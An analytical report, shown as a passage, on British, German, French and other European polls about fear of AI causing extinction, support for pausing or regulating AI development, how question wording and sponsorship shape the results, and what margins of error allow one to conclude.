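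Two British surveys taken four months apart show how large this effect can be. In August 2025, at most 16% of Britons picked AI from the list of causes. In December, 75% of adults in the United Kingdom told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity, 29% of them "very" concerned. There was no wave of warnings like that of September 2026 between the two surveys. "A threat to humanity" is much broader than extinction, and some people may have been thinking of mass unemployment or the end of democracy, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap of nearly 60 points.

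The low figures are not simply due to people forgetting about AI. Rethink Priorities' *British Public Perception of Existential Risks* (2024) asked respondents to name the three most likely causes of extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list. About 9% mentioned AI, close to the 10% who mentioned natural disasters. Far more mentioned climate change (58%), nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction (42%) and pandemics (37%). Putting AI on a list thus added at most seven or eight points. The much higher figures come from asking whether AI is a worry, rather than whether it is one of the worst dangers. On this evidence, that difference matters more than prompting.

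Some list questions are too coarse to measure attitudes to AI. YouGov (2022) asked 1,747 British adults whether human extinction, if it happened, would more likely result from technology or from an environmental cause, and 27% chose technology while 51% chose the environment. But the question gave both AI and nuclear weapons as examples of technology, and YouGov's other surveys suggest that most of the 27% had nuclear weapons in mind.

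### Whether fear has grown

YouGov in Britain and Bitkom in Germany have repeated some of their questions, though not all of these are about extinction itself. The British figures in the table come from YouGov's articles, including *There has been a 10pt increase in the number who see artificial* (2023). Bitkom's figures appear in Epoch Times' *Umfrage*, Euro Security's *BITKOM* (2023) and PCtipp's *Jeder Dritte nutzt mindestens einmal pro Woche KI*.

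| Question | Country | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Robots or AI among the three likeliest causes of extinction | Britain | 5% (2016), 7% (February 2022), 17% (2023), 9–16% (August 2025) |
| First thought about AI is the risk to humanity's survival | Britain | 17% (May 2023), 18% (autumn 2023) |
| Fear that machines will take away people's power to decide for themselves | Germany | 46% (2020), 35% (2023) |
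| Worry that AI is getting too much power | Germany | 44% (2025), 49% (spring 2026) |
| AI is more of an opportunity than a danger | Germany | 73% (2023), 74% (2025), 69% (spring 2026) |

The clearest rise was in Britain, by ten points between February 2022 and the late spring of 2023. That is about five times the margin of error for samples of this size, and AI was the only cause on the list to gain support. ChatGPT had been released in the meantime, and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had just published a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

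Even so, the share of Britons who thought an extinction event likely in their own lifetime stayed at around one in ten. People had apparently moved AI up their list of possible causes without thinking extinction itself more likely. But the share who thought the government should make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 44% in 2022 and 64% in 2023, close to the 62% who said the same about meteorites.

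The rise then stopped. By autumn 2023, YouGov's questions about attitudes to AI got essentially the same answers as six months before. In August 2025, at most 16% of Britons named AI as a likely cause of extinction, slightly below the 2023 figure. Had the share kept growing at even half its earlier pace, it would have passed 25%. The 2023 and 2025 lists may not have matched exactly, which could explain a few points but hardly a difference of that size. Chatbots became much more capable over those two years, but that did not by itself lead more Britons to name AI as a likely cause.

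The share of people in Germany who feared that AI would take decisions out of people's hands fell by 11 points between 2020 and early 2023, well outside the margin of error of about ±4 points. Bitkom's question used the verb *entmündigen*, which originally meant to place an adult under legal guardianship. Support for banning AI in certain fields fell from 44% to 34% over the same period. Bitkom published these results in February 2023, when many people had just tried a chatbot for the first time and before that spring's warnings about extinction.

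German opinion later moved slightly the other way. Worry that AI was getting too much power rose by five points in the year to spring 2026. If both samples had about 1,000 people, this only just exceeds the margin of error of ±4.4 points. The five-point fall in the share who saw AI as an opportunity is slightly firmer evidence, with a margin of ±3.9. But the share of Germans with no worries about AI at all also doubled that year, to 11%.

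The October 2026 question, on which 56% saw AI as more of a chance than a risk, is probably not the same one that produced the earlier figure of 69%. It was about humanity, and respondents heard it in a survey about machines that act without people. Some of the 13-point difference may be a real loss of confidence after the summer's incidents, but Bitkom's figures can't separate this from the effect of the new wording.

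Ralf Wintergerst, Bitkom's president, attributed the high level of fear to "theoretical alarmism" and the many security incidents, which he said had destroyed a great deal of trust. He may be right, but a single result from October can't show that.

The most recent figure in the table dates from spring 2026, so none of these series shows whether public opinion changed over the summer. In September, YouGov described Britons as "increasingly worried about the impact of AI", but that increase may reflect concern about jobs or schools rather than extinction.

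In a September poll by the British firm Opinium, almost one in four Britons said they had stopped using AI or were using it less because of warnings that it could threaten humanity, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. Most of them had cut down rather than stopped. Among people aged 18 to 34, the share was around a third, perhaps because they used AI more to begin with. People are poor judges of why their habits change, and they can easily claim a respectable reason when the question supplies it. Records of use would be better evidence. Still, the answers suggest that the warnings reached people who don't usually follow debates about AI.

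The United States has a more direct comparison. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026 but barely changed among conservatives. Europeans may have reacted differently, especially as caution about AI follows party lines less closely in Europe. YouGov could find out by repeating its August 2025 list, which provides a starting figure for Germany, France, Spain, Italy, Denmark and Britain. The British share more than doubled in 15 months after 2022, so the question can pick up a sudden change in opinion. It would still miss anyone who had become more afraid of AI but feared three other things more.

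## How the wording of a pause question changes the answer

Between 11 and 15 September 2026, two polls asked Germans whether AI development should pause. YouGov found 64% in favour, 20% against and 17% undecided. Public First, in its six-country poll for POLITICO, found 45.1% in favour. Public First put the same question to the French and found slightly higher support (48.3%), with Germany the lowest of the six countries. Comparing YouGov's German figure with Public First's French one would wrongly suggest that Germans were far keener on a pause than the French.

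### The two questions side by side

YouGov asked its question for a digital-policy briefing from Süddeutsche Zeitung Dossier, a specialist news service of the Munich newspaper. A report by the news agency epd, published in the Protestant weekly Sonntagsblatt (2026), paraphrases the question. Reports on Public First's question also paraphrase most of it, so the table compares the questions' content rather than their exact wording.

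| | YouGov | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | A temporary halt to developing particularly powerful AI systems ("vorübergehenden Entwicklungsstopp besonders leistungsfähiger Systeme") | A pause in further development, to reduce the risks |
| Condition | Experts seriously doubt that the risks can be adequately controlled ("wenn Fachleute große Zweifel daran haben, dass die Risiken ausreichend kontrolliert werden können") | None |
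| Premise | None | AI is already good enough |
| Alternative | Not supporting the halt | Continuing development to bring "significant benefits" |
| Respondents | 2,161 eligible voters, 11–14 September | More than 2,000 adults, 13–15 September |
| In favour | 64% | 45.1% |
| Against | 20% | 30.6–39.8% |
| Undecided | 17% | about 15–24% |

Public First's range for "against" covers all six countries, and the range for "undecided" is what that leaves over in Germany.

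Translation may have affected the answers a little. News reports on the POLITICO poll translate "good enough" differently. Digi24 uses the Romanian for "good enough", To Pontiki writes "sufficiently developed" in Greek, and Clubic uses the French "suffisamment performante" (capable enough). Someone might consider today's AI quite capable but not good. Public First also had to choose among these meanings for its German questionnaire.

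### What chance and the samples can explain

With 2,161 respondents in one poll and about 2,000 in the other, the margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.64 × 0.36/2,161 + 0.451 × 0.549/2,000) ≈ 0.030

or ±3.0 points. The gap is 18.9 points, more than six times as large. For a gap of that size to fall within the margin, each poll would have needed a sample of only about 50 people.

A change of opinion is also unlikely to explain the difference, because the two polls overlapped on 13 and 14 September. If that month's warnings were raising support for a pause, the poll that finished later should have found more support.

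The two firms also sampled different populations. Roughly one adult in seven in Germany can't vote in federal elections, mostly because they aren't German citizens. YouGov's sample excluded these people, while Public First's could include them. But even if none of them wanted a pause, adding them to YouGov's sample would lower support from 64% to only about 55%. If their support were 20 points below that of voters, a large gap, the total would drop by about three points.

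A different mix of men and women, or of young and old, can't account for the gap either. YouGov found majority support for the halt in every demographic group it reported, so reweighting those groups could not bring overall support down to 45%. Support was 61% even among voters for the far-right AfD.

The two panels could still differ in traits that the pollsters did not measure. YouGov's panel might, for example, attract people who are more wary of technology than Public First's volunteers. Such differences between online panels are common but usually amount to a few points. A 19-point difference between two established firms asking the same question would be highly unusual.

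### What the wording can explain

YouGov asked whether people would support a halt *if* experts had serious doubts about controlling the risks. The 64% who said they would therefore includes both people who want a halt now and people who would want one only in that situation. Sonntagsblatt reports in its opening sentence that almost two-thirds of Germans call for a temporary halt, but doesn't mention the condition until two sentences later.

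Some respondents may have thought that the condition already held. In late July more than 1,200 employees of large American AI laboratories had signed a letter asking for international coordination and slower development, according to Clubic. But To Pontiki reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and the former White House adviser David Sacks have played down the dangers. The question, at least in epd's paraphrase, did not specify how many experts must have doubts, or which ones. Someone who thought Coxon's warning was enough could answer yes, and so could someone who was waiting for most computer scientists to agree.

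The 20% who opposed the halt did so even on the assumption that experts seriously doubted the risks could be controlled, which makes their answer more informative than opposition to a plain pause would be. They may distrust experts, expect other countries to carry on, or value the benefits of AI more than safety.

Public First's question gave respondents a reason to reject the pause, because the alternative included a promise of significant benefits. YouGov's question, as reported, had no such argument. It asked about a single proposal, so some respondents may have agreed only because people tend to agree with whatever is put to them. Both differences should make YouGov's figure higher, as should the narrower scope of its halt, which was temporary and limited to particularly powerful systems. A respondent could support that without expecting any interruption to the chatbot on their phone.

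The premise in Public First's question could have shifted the answers in either direction, because it may put off people who find today's AI unreliable and appeal to people who are content with it.

YouGov found 20% against a halt, while at least 30.6% of Germans chose continued development in Public First's poll. At least 10.6 points of the gap therefore reflect lower opposition, so the change is not mainly due to undecided people making up their minds. Apparently, a substantial number of Germans prefer continued development when a pollster mentions its benefits but do not oppose a halt when told of experts' doubts.

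American results suggest that support can be high without the condition about experts. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) reports the polling company's survey of 1,509 American adults that summer. Verasight told respondents that "some experts" had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. Sixty-seven per cent were in favour, 16% were against and 17% were unsure, almost the same split as in YouGov's German poll. Public First's question drew 48% support from Americans a year later, so the gap between the two types of question was about 19 points in the United States as well.

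Verasight mentioned experts in its question but did not ask respondents to assume that those experts had serious doubts. Like YouGov, it named no benefits of continuing and did not claim that AI was good enough. This is modest evidence that the alternative and the premise in Public First's question account for more of the German gap than YouGov's condition does. The evidence is modest because the phrase "until stronger regulations are in place" may reassure people much as YouGov's condition does, and because the two American polls were a year apart.

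A simple question about support can also make opinion look firmer than it is. In Verasight's poll, only 36.1% of Americans strongly favoured the pause, and 30.6% somewhat favoured it. People with mild preferences are probably the most likely to change sides when a question includes an argument for continuing AI development.

### Why two polls cannot divide the gap

The 18.9-point gap between the two polls in Germany has at least five possible causes: the condition, the promised benefits, the premise, the scope of the halt and the survey panels. Many combinations of these effects would produce the same gap, so the two polls alone can't show how much each one contributed.

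The effects may not add together, either. In the table below, 64% and 45% are real results and the other two figures are invented. For simplicity, the example treats the condition and the promised benefits as the only things that mattered.

| | No benefits mentioned | Benefits of continuing mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| No condition | 55% | 45% |
| Experts doubt that the risks can be controlled | 64% | 60% |

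If removing the benefits from Public First's question raised support from 45% to 55%, adding the condition would then raise it by another 9 points to 64%. If adding the condition first raised support by 15 points to 60%, removing the benefits would then add only 4. The condition would therefore account for either 9 or 15 of the 19 points, depending on the order. This would happen if people discounted the promised benefits once they had heard that experts doubted anyone could control the technology. Pollsters would need all four results to detect such an effect, and the two German polls provide only two.

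A split-sample experiment could show how much the wording matters. The pollster randomly assigns respondents in a single survey to different versions of a question. The groups then differ only by chance, so any difference in their answers larger than chance would explain must come from the wording. Pollsters routinely use this technique. For example, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), an American survey on an unrelated subject, gave half of its respondents the answer options in reverse order.

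A pollster could include or omit YouGov's condition, the promised benefits and the claim that AI is good enough, which makes eight versions of the pause question. With 2,000 respondents, each version would go to 250 people. The pollster could still measure the average effect of the condition by comparing the 1,000 people who saw it with the 1,000 who did not. The margin of error on that comparison would be at most ±4.4 points, which is small enough to detect an effect of ten points but not to distinguish three from five. Reducing the margin to ±2 points would take about 9,600 respondents. The margin would double for a test of whether the condition matters less when the question also mentions benefits, because that test compares two differences.

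No pollster seems to have tested different wordings of a pause question in Germany. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about pausing certain kinds of AI development, using more than one wording, and support ranged only from 58% to 61%. Small changes in framing may therefore matter little as long as the question still asks whether people support or oppose a pause. Switching from that format to a choice between two arguments probably matters more.

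Even a perfect experiment would not show which wording is right. YouGov's question is closer to the situation in which a government might order a halt, since few governments would do so without serious concern among experts. Public First's question is closer to a public debate, in which opponents would raise the possible drawbacks of a halt. The pause was ahead in both polls, by 44 points in YouGov's and by between 5.3 and 14.5 points in Public First's German sample.

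### Party, sex and age in the YouGov poll

Support for the halt was highest among voters for the Greens (72%) and the centre-left SPD (70%), followed by the Left (67%), the conservative CDU/CSU (63%) and the AfD (61%). If the sample matched the turnout and results of the 2025 federal election, it contained only about 210 Green voters and 370 AfD voters, and the margin of error on the difference between them would be about ±8 points. If all five groups supported the halt equally, chance alone would still produce a gap of more than 11 points between the highest and lowest about one time in twenty.

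When parties are combined, German voters on the left seem somewhat more in favour of a halt than those on the right. On the same assumption, about 70% of voters for the Greens, the SPD and the Left supported one, compared with 62% of CDU/CSU and AfD voters. The margin of error on that eight-point difference is just under ±5. The French results are only weak evidence of the same pattern. In both countries the gap is much smaller than the one between Harris and Trump voters.

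Sonntagsblatt breaks down opposition to the halt by sex, but not support. Men opposed it more often than women (24% against 16%), a difference well outside the margin of error of about ±3.5 points. This does not necessarily mean that women supported it more, because more of them may have been undecided.

Support tended to be higher in older age groups, which fits Bitkom's finding that older Germans were more afraid of AI wiping out humanity. In France, adults under 25 supported a pause most, but that result comes from a small group who were asked a different question.

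### What a pause question leaves open

Neither question, as reported, gave a length for the pause. The open letter that made the idea widely known in 2023 called for at least six months, which many people could accept as a precaution. A halt that lasted until someone proved advanced AI safe might never end. In Opinium's September poll, which did specify an end point, 37% of British adults said that development of the most powerful systems should pause "until stronger safeguards are in place", according to LBC. But that wording leaves open who decides when the safeguards are strong enough, and companies and campaigners would probably choose very different dates.

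Who must stop matters especially in Europe, because the EU has almost no developers of the most advanced models. A halt confined to Germany would interrupt little of the work that people fear, while one that covered American and Chinese laboratories would need their governments' agreement. News reports can make different policies sound alike. *To Pontiki* writes that Ursula von der Leyen had taken up the calls for a pause, but the article describes an invitation to the laboratories to discuss how the EU could support the industry's own efforts to set the pace. Someone who wants a compulsory halt may find that far too weak.

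In October 2026, the polling institute Forsa surveyed 1,000 people in Germany for the magazine *Internationale Politik*, asking about worldwide rules for the use of AI rather than a pause. 70% considered such rules very important and another 19% important, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Große Mehrheit für weltweit gültige KI-Regeln* (2026). People who consider worldwide rules important could still want Germany to act alone if no agreement is possible, or to do nothing until every country joins.

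Parties differed much more in this survey than in YouGov's. Only 49% of AfD voters found worldwide rules very important, compared with 93% of Green voters. Another 26% of AfD voters found them of little or no importance, compared with at most 4% of voters for any other party whose figures the article gives. In YouGov's survey, support for a halt was only 11 points lower among AfD voters than among Green voters. This may be because many AfD voters are wary of AI but dislike international regulation. If so, a question about a pause under a global treaty might divide German parties much more than YouGov's question did. This is only a hypothesis, because one survey measured importance and the other measured support.

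The poll questions also don't include how anyone would check that laboratories had stopped. Training the largest models requires data centres with many thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors could in principle monitor, but software improvements and smaller experiments are easier to hide. A respondent who thinks a pause is desirable but impossible to enforce has no obvious answer in either poll, and no European media or academic poll seems to have included a question on whether support depends on inspections.

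Polls cover the downsides of a pause only slightly better. Public First's alternative mentioned the benefits people might miss, and its separate question on international competition asked whether they would accept falling behind. But these downsides are vague, and nobody seems to have asked Europeans whether they would still support a pause if, for example, it delayed a medical treatment by several years or reduced the value of their pension fund.

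### Stopping development altogether

Among European polls, Opinium's also came closest to measuring support for a ban. Besides the 37% who wanted a pause, 18% said development should stop altogether. If these were two answers to the same question, as LBC's report suggests, 55% of British adults wanted at least a pause.

Public First did not offer respondents a permanent stop, so the 50.8% of Britons who chose a pause in its poll probably include many who would have preferred a permanent stop. Opinium's figure for a pause was lower, at 37%, probably because some supporters of a pause chose a stronger option that its poll offered, rather than because far fewer Britons wanted a pause.

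The 18% measures support for stopping AI development altogether, which goes much further than banning superintelligence. A ban would still let companies improve weaker systems, so someone who wants better translation software but no machine that surpasses humanity would support the ban and reject the complete stop. Opinium's respondents could also choose a pause, which may have attracted people who would have accepted a ban if it had been the only option. Support for banning superintelligence could therefore be well above 18%. Campaign groups have asked about such a ban, but no European news outlet or academic body seems to have done so.

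## Accepting slower AI in exchange for regulation

The pause polls of September 2026 did not cover Italy, the Netherlands, Poland or Romania. The closest evidence from those countries is a YouGov question about whether people would accept slower AI in exchange for regulation. Majorities said they would in all seven EU countries where YouGov asked. It is much less clear whether those majorities would want a pause, because YouGov presented slower AI as a downside of regulation rather than as a goal.

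### The seven-country survey

Between 23 September and 1 October 2025, YouGov asked people in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain whether it matters more for governments to "put effective regulations in place, even if this slows down the development of AI" or for AI to be "developed freely, even if this means that the industry is less regulated". Depending on the country, 55% to 73% chose regulation and 11% to 20% chose free development.

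The table also shows net scores for people's views of AI's effects, calculated as the share who called the effect positive minus the share who called it negative. The scores come from a YouGov research paper by English, Posthofen and colleagues.

| Country | Regulation first | Free development first | Effect on society | Effect on European growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 73% | 16% | +20 | +18 |
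| Germany | 59% | 19% | −5 | +5 |
| Romania | 55% | 20% | +17 | +12 |
| France | 59–73% | 11–19% | −13 | −14 |
| Italy | 59–73% | 11–19% | +3 | +5 |
| Netherlands | 59–73% | 11–19% | +2 | +10 |
| Poland | 59–73% | 11–19% | +1 | +10 |

The ranges for the last four countries follow from the other results. Romania and Germany had the lowest support for regulation and the highest for free development, and Spain had the highest support for regulation. None of the top three had support for free development as low as 11%, so at least one of the last four must have had that figure.

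Half of Spaniards thought AI's effect on society was positive, and 30% thought it was negative. The French were the most pessimistic, with 31% positive and 44% negative. *Europeans are embracing AI, but still want tighter regulations*, a Euronews article by Trindade Pereira and Yilmaz (2025), wrongly presents the positive shares on society for Spain (50%) and Romania (48%) as views on economic growth. The positive shares on growth were 39% in Spain and 36% in Romania.

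Part of the 18-point gap between Spain and Romania arises because more Romanians were undecided. About 11% of Spaniards answered "don't know", against 26% of Romanians and 22% of Germans. Among people who chose a side, 82% of Spaniards, 76% of Germans and 73% of Romanians preferred regulation, which narrows the gap between Spain and Romania to nine points. Among all respondents, the four-point gap between Germany and Romania is within its margin of error of ±4.3 points.

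### What counted as regulation

Respondents had to choose between two statements, so a tendency to agree with everything can't explain the large majorities. The wording may have contributed to them, however. One statement described the regulations as "effective", and few people would object to rules that work. The statement for free development mentioned no benefit that might make up for weaker rules, such as better medicine or higher wages.

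The result also doesn't support the Euronews headline's suggestion that Europeans want stricter rules than they have. Someone content with the EU's AI Act could choose the statement about regulation, and so could someone who finds the Act far too weak. In the same survey, YouGov asked whether the EU's rules for social media companies were too relaxed, and 42% of Germans thought so, but it didn't ask the equivalent question about AI.

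People can also want effective rules without being confident that anyone will write them. Pew Research Center (2025) found that around seven in ten adults in Germany and the Netherlands trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, but only around four in ten in Italy did. At least 59% of Italians put regulation first in YouGov's survey, so roughly a fifth or more of Italians apparently wanted effective rules but didn't trust the EU to provide them. Some may prefer national rules. Others may doubt that the rules they want will ever exist, and it is hard to say how much delay in AI development they would accept for the rules they actually expect.

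### Who puts regulation first

Among the seven countries, support for regulation was not highest where people were most negative about AI, which suggests that it is not mainly a sign of fear. Spaniards were the most positive about AI's effect on society and also the keenest on regulation. At least 23% of them must have held both views, because the two shares add up to 123%. Romanians were nearly as positive about AI but the least keen on regulation. Opinion of AI was much worse in Britain than in any of the seven countries, but the share choosing regulation there, 78%, was only five points higher than in Spain.

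Differences within Germany point the same way. Among Germans aged 65 and over, 56% thought AI's effect on society negative, compared with 34% of those aged 35 to 44, yet support for regulation was almost identical (62% and 61%). AfD voters were more negative about AI than voters for the other parties that YouGov reported, and had the lowest support for regulation:

| 2025 vote | AI's effect on society is negative | Regulation first | Free development first | Don't know |
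|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 43% | 76% | 14% | 10% |
| SPD | 43% | 63% | 16% | 21% |
| CDU/CSU | 36% | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| AfD | 49% | 52% | 18% | 30% |

Support for regulation was 24 points higher among Green voters than AfD voters, a gap well outside its margin of error of about ±11 points. AfD voters were less likely than CDU/CSU voters to favour free development, and many were undecided. Some may dislike both AI and the governments that would regulate it, which would also fit AfD voters' answers on worldwide rules and on a halt.

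Using support for regulation as a measure of support for a pause may count people who want rules but no slowdown, and miss people who would welcome a slowdown but don't want more government rules.

Romanian voters show a similar pattern. Among voters for the liberal Save Romania Union, 63% thought AI's effect on society positive and 74% put regulation first, so at least 37% held both views. Fewer voters for the nationalist AUR thought AI's effect positive (50%), but fewer also put regulation first (54%), and 28% preferred free development, the highest share among the four parties in YouGov's Romanian tables.

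German men were slightly more likely than women to choose regulation (62% against 56%) and also more likely to choose free development (24% against 13%). Both figures were lower for women because 30% of them were undecided. Among Germans with a view, about 81% of women and 72% of men preferred regulation, so men are probably not more cautious than women.

### How the price changes the answer

The phrase "slows down the development of AI" doesn't specify what respondents would lose or when, and the companies developing the most advanced AI are mostly American. Many respondents may not have thought they were giving up anything. Even in Spain, the most hopeful country, only 39% expected AI to help European growth. For someone who expects no benefit from faster AI, slowing it is no sacrifice, and someone who dislikes the technology may welcome the delay.

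Others may think regulation helps business. Nice-Premium's *ODOXA Survey* reports that 67% of respondents in an Odoxa poll centred on the Alpes-Maritimes, a department in the south of France, saw the AI Act as good for competitiveness. A local poll is weak evidence about France as a whole, but it shows that many people don't accept the trade-off pollsters present.

Competitiveness may not have weighed heavily anyway. IE University's *European Tech Insights* (2025) surveyed 3,010 adults in ten countries, including all seven of YouGov's, and only 22% considered competitiveness Europe's most important technological goal. But respondents were ranking goals, so the other 78% may still care about competitiveness and would perhaps object if a pollster told them their own country would lose.

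The French results suggest that fewer people accept slower AI when the question mentions falling behind other countries. In 2025, at least 59% of French respondents to YouGov put regulation first even if it slowed AI down. A year later, only 42.6% told Public First they would accept safer development that left France behind other countries. Slower development in France would quite possibly have the same result, but YouGov's question did not mention it. The polls differ in other ways, so the gap of at least 16 points is only a rough guide to the effect of mentioning rivals.

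A French poll from June 2026 falls between these two results. The polling company Elabe surveyed the public for the regional government of Hauts-de-France, which presented the findings at an AI summit in Lille. According to the French technology site KultureGeek, 46% wanted strong regulation of AI's development even if it slowed innovation, and only 10% thought no regulation was needed for now. The remaining 44% presumably preferred lighter rules or had no opinion. Support for strong rules was at least 13 points lower than in YouGov's French poll, but opposition to rules was no higher.

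Two differences in wording probably explain much of this. "Strong" regulation implies stricter rules than "effective" regulation, so anyone who wants moderate rules would choose "effective" but not "strong". Elabe also asked about accepting slower *innovation*, a word with more pleasant associations than AI. Someone willing to wait longer for the next chatbot might hesitate to delay innovation in general.

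In the same poll, 54% saw AI as a threat. At least 8% of respondents must have done so without choosing strong regulation, so here too people with a negative view of AI did not always choose the strictest answer. KultureGeek argues that the demand for control extends well beyond people who reject the technology. The figures partly support this. Since 35% of respondents did not use AI, at least 11% must have been users who wanted strong rules. Many of those who saw a threat may have been thinking of jobs rather than human survival, since two-thirds of respondents expected AI to damage the job market.

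YouGov also asked whether authorities should enforce their rules on large technology companies at the risk of annoying Donald Trump, or hold back to improve relations with him. In Romania, 43% chose enforcement and 29% chose better relations. Support for enforcement there was 12 points lower than support for AI regulation. It was also eight points lower in Spain, at 65%, and at least six points lower in France and Italy, both at 53%. In Germany, it was five points higher, at 64%. English and colleagues attribute part of the overall result to Trump's unpopularity, and some Germans may well have favoured enforcement because it would annoy him.

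So naming a specific loss reduces support only when respondents care about what they would lose. Asking about medicine is therefore a harder test of support than asking about diplomacy, because 61% of Germans told YouGov in August 2025 that AI had been good for healthcare.

Support for regulation was highest in Forsa's German survey of October 2026, which didn't mention any trade-off. According to Rhein-Zeitung, 89% called worldwide AI rules important or very important, and only 9% considered them unimportant. The 89% is 30 points above German support for regulation in YouGov's survey. The summer's incidents may explain some of the gap, but the questions were also very different. People can call a rule important without giving anything up, and worldwide rules avoid the fear that competitors will ignore them.

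Groups in Forsa's survey differed much more in how strongly they supported worldwide rules than in whether they supported them. Among people aged 18 to 29, 47% called such rules "very important", compared with 77% of those aged 60 and over. Including those who answered "important" raises the youngest group's figure to 85%, close to the national total. Respondents with the *Abitur*, the German university-entrance qualification, chose "very important" more often (79%) than those with a basic school-leaving certificate (61%). The age gap resembles the one in Bitkom's question on extinction from the same month. Fear of AI may therefore affect how urgent people find regulation more than whether they want it.

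### From accepting a delay to wanting one

Many people who accept slower AI in exchange for regulation may think like patients who accept that clinical trials will delay a new drug. These patients do not usually want drug research to stop, and they would be pleased if the trials took half as long and were just as reliable.

YouGov's question can't separate people who would accept slower AI in exchange for regulation from people who want a slowdown for its own sake. It offered only two of the four possible combinations of rules and speed, strong rules with slower AI and weak rules with faster AI. Someone whose first choice is strong rules with fast development could therefore give the same answer as someone whose first choice is strong rules with slow development. To tell them apart, a pollster would have to keep the rules constant, for example by asking whether people would prefer fast or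 slow development if both were equally well regulated.

The results can be read as latent support for slowing down AI. Most people chose the statement that included the words "slows down the development of AI". At a summit in Paris in February 2025, European leaders had promised less regulation and more investment to avoid falling behind. Seven months later, no more than a fifth of the public in any of the seven countries preferred free development. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, had similarly concluded from an April 2025 survey that citizens do not want AI rules weakened. People may also favour regulation because they expect it to slow the companies down, but pollsters cannot find this out unless they offer a slowdown as a goal. When YouGov offered Germans a conditional halt, the split was 64% to 20%, similar to the 59% to 19% on regulation a year before.

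The other reading is that Europeans want AI regulated but would rather not halt its development. Spain's combination of optimism about AI and high support for regulation fits this reading better, because people who think AI is good for society have a reason to want more of it. In August 2025, Italians also thought that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, by 36% to 22%. In the pollster Mandate's nine-country survey, 35% of people in continental Europe thought AI was already having a negative effect on society, according to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*.

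A French survey from spring 2026 is a more direct check because it asked the same people about both priorities and pace. The polling company OpinionWay conducted it for CeSIA, a French organisation that campaigns on AI safety. According to CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA*, 62% thought AI should be geared above all to safety, rights and ethics, and 21% to performance and innovation, but only 42% wanted to slow AI development sharply or pause it temporarily. At least 20% of respondents therefore put safety first without asking for a sharp slowdown or a pause.

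Among respondents who put safety first, the share who wanted a sharp slowdown was probably between 42% and 68%. It would be 42%, the same as in the whole sample, if the two answers were unrelated, and 68% (42 divided by 62) if everyone who wanted a sharp slowdown also put safety first. The true share is likely to be between these limits because the two attitudes probably go together to some extent. It would be higher if OpinionWay had counted people who wanted a mild slowdown. CeSIA has an interest in high figures for both questions, but that doesn't obviously affect the gap between them. Its headline, that only 8% want to speed AI up, is easy to misread, because half of the respondents chose neither acceleration nor a sharp slowdown, and many of them may have been content with the current pace.

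Polls by different firms show a similar gap between support for regulation and support for a pause. Public First found 45.1% support for a pause in Germany in September 2026, about 14 points below the support for regulation in YouGov's 2025 survey. The gap was at least 11 points in France and at least 22 in Spain, where Public First found no more than 50.8% support for a pause. Opinion may have changed in the year between the two surveys, but the warnings of September 2026 should, if anything, have raised support for a pause and narrowed the gap.

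The answers on regulation are good evidence that most people in these countries would tolerate slower AI, but weak evidence that they want it. Even tolerance matters politically, because a government whose rules delayed new models would probably meet little public resistance, at least until voters noticed they were missing something.

In Germany, France and Spain, support for a pause was about 62% to 82% as high as support for regulation. Applying that range to the other four countries gives only a rough guess. If it held in Romania, somewhere between 34% and 45% of Romanians would choose a pause in a question like Public First's. For Italy, the Netherlands and Poland, the estimates run from about 36% to 60%, which is too wide to show whether a majority would choose one.

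## Polls paid for by campaign groups and industry

Several of the earlier European questions about slowing AI or banning superintelligence came from groups that campaign for both, while Google has paid for large surveys of how people use AI and what they hope for from it. These sponsors have an interest in the results. The firms that conduct the polls also work for newspapers and universities, and a sponsor seldom needs to falsify anything, because it can choose questions likely to produce answers that favour its side.

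### Who paid for what

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, has commissioned at least two polls from YouGov. More than 125 UK lawmakers back its call to treat superintelligence as a security threat, and it is also active in Germany, according to Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*

YouGov conducted the first poll on 18 and 19 October 2023. ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that 57% supported slowing the increase in AI capabilities and 24% opposed it. In the same poll, 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI. The second poll covered 2,344 UK adults on 16 and 17 January 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 73% favoured halting the quick development of superintelligence and 60% favoured prohibiting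 AI that could become smarter than humans.

About 60% of Britons supported a ban on superintelligence when asked about it directly, far more than the 18% who told Opinium that all AI development should stop. At least 13% of the 2025 respondents wanted to halt the quick development of superintelligence but did not support prohibiting it. The 2023 results were almost the same, with 74% wanting policy to prevent AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities and 60% wanting to prevent it outright. British opinion seems to have changed little in the 15 months between the 2023 and 2025 polls, unless different wording hid a change.

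The Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to demand AI regulation, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57% were concerned about AI's effect on jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships, while only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. It also reports that around 60% were concerned about loss of control in "various polls", including Seismic's. The survey's figures combine all five countries, so they don't show what Poles or Germans thought.

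Google paid Ipsos to survey about 1,000 adults in each of 21 countries between 22 September and 10 October 2025. Eight of the countries were European: Belgium, France, Germany, Poland, Spain, Italy, the United Kingdom and Ireland. Ipsos found its European respondents through online panels and "river sampling", which recruits people while they browse other websites. Ipsos published the questions and the results for every country. Ipsos (2025) reports results from the 2024 survey.

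| Sponsor | Pollster and date | Respondents | A main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | YouGov, October 2023 | Britain | 57% support slowing AI |
| ControlAI | YouGov, January 2025 | 2,344 UK adults | 73% would halt quick development of superintelligence |
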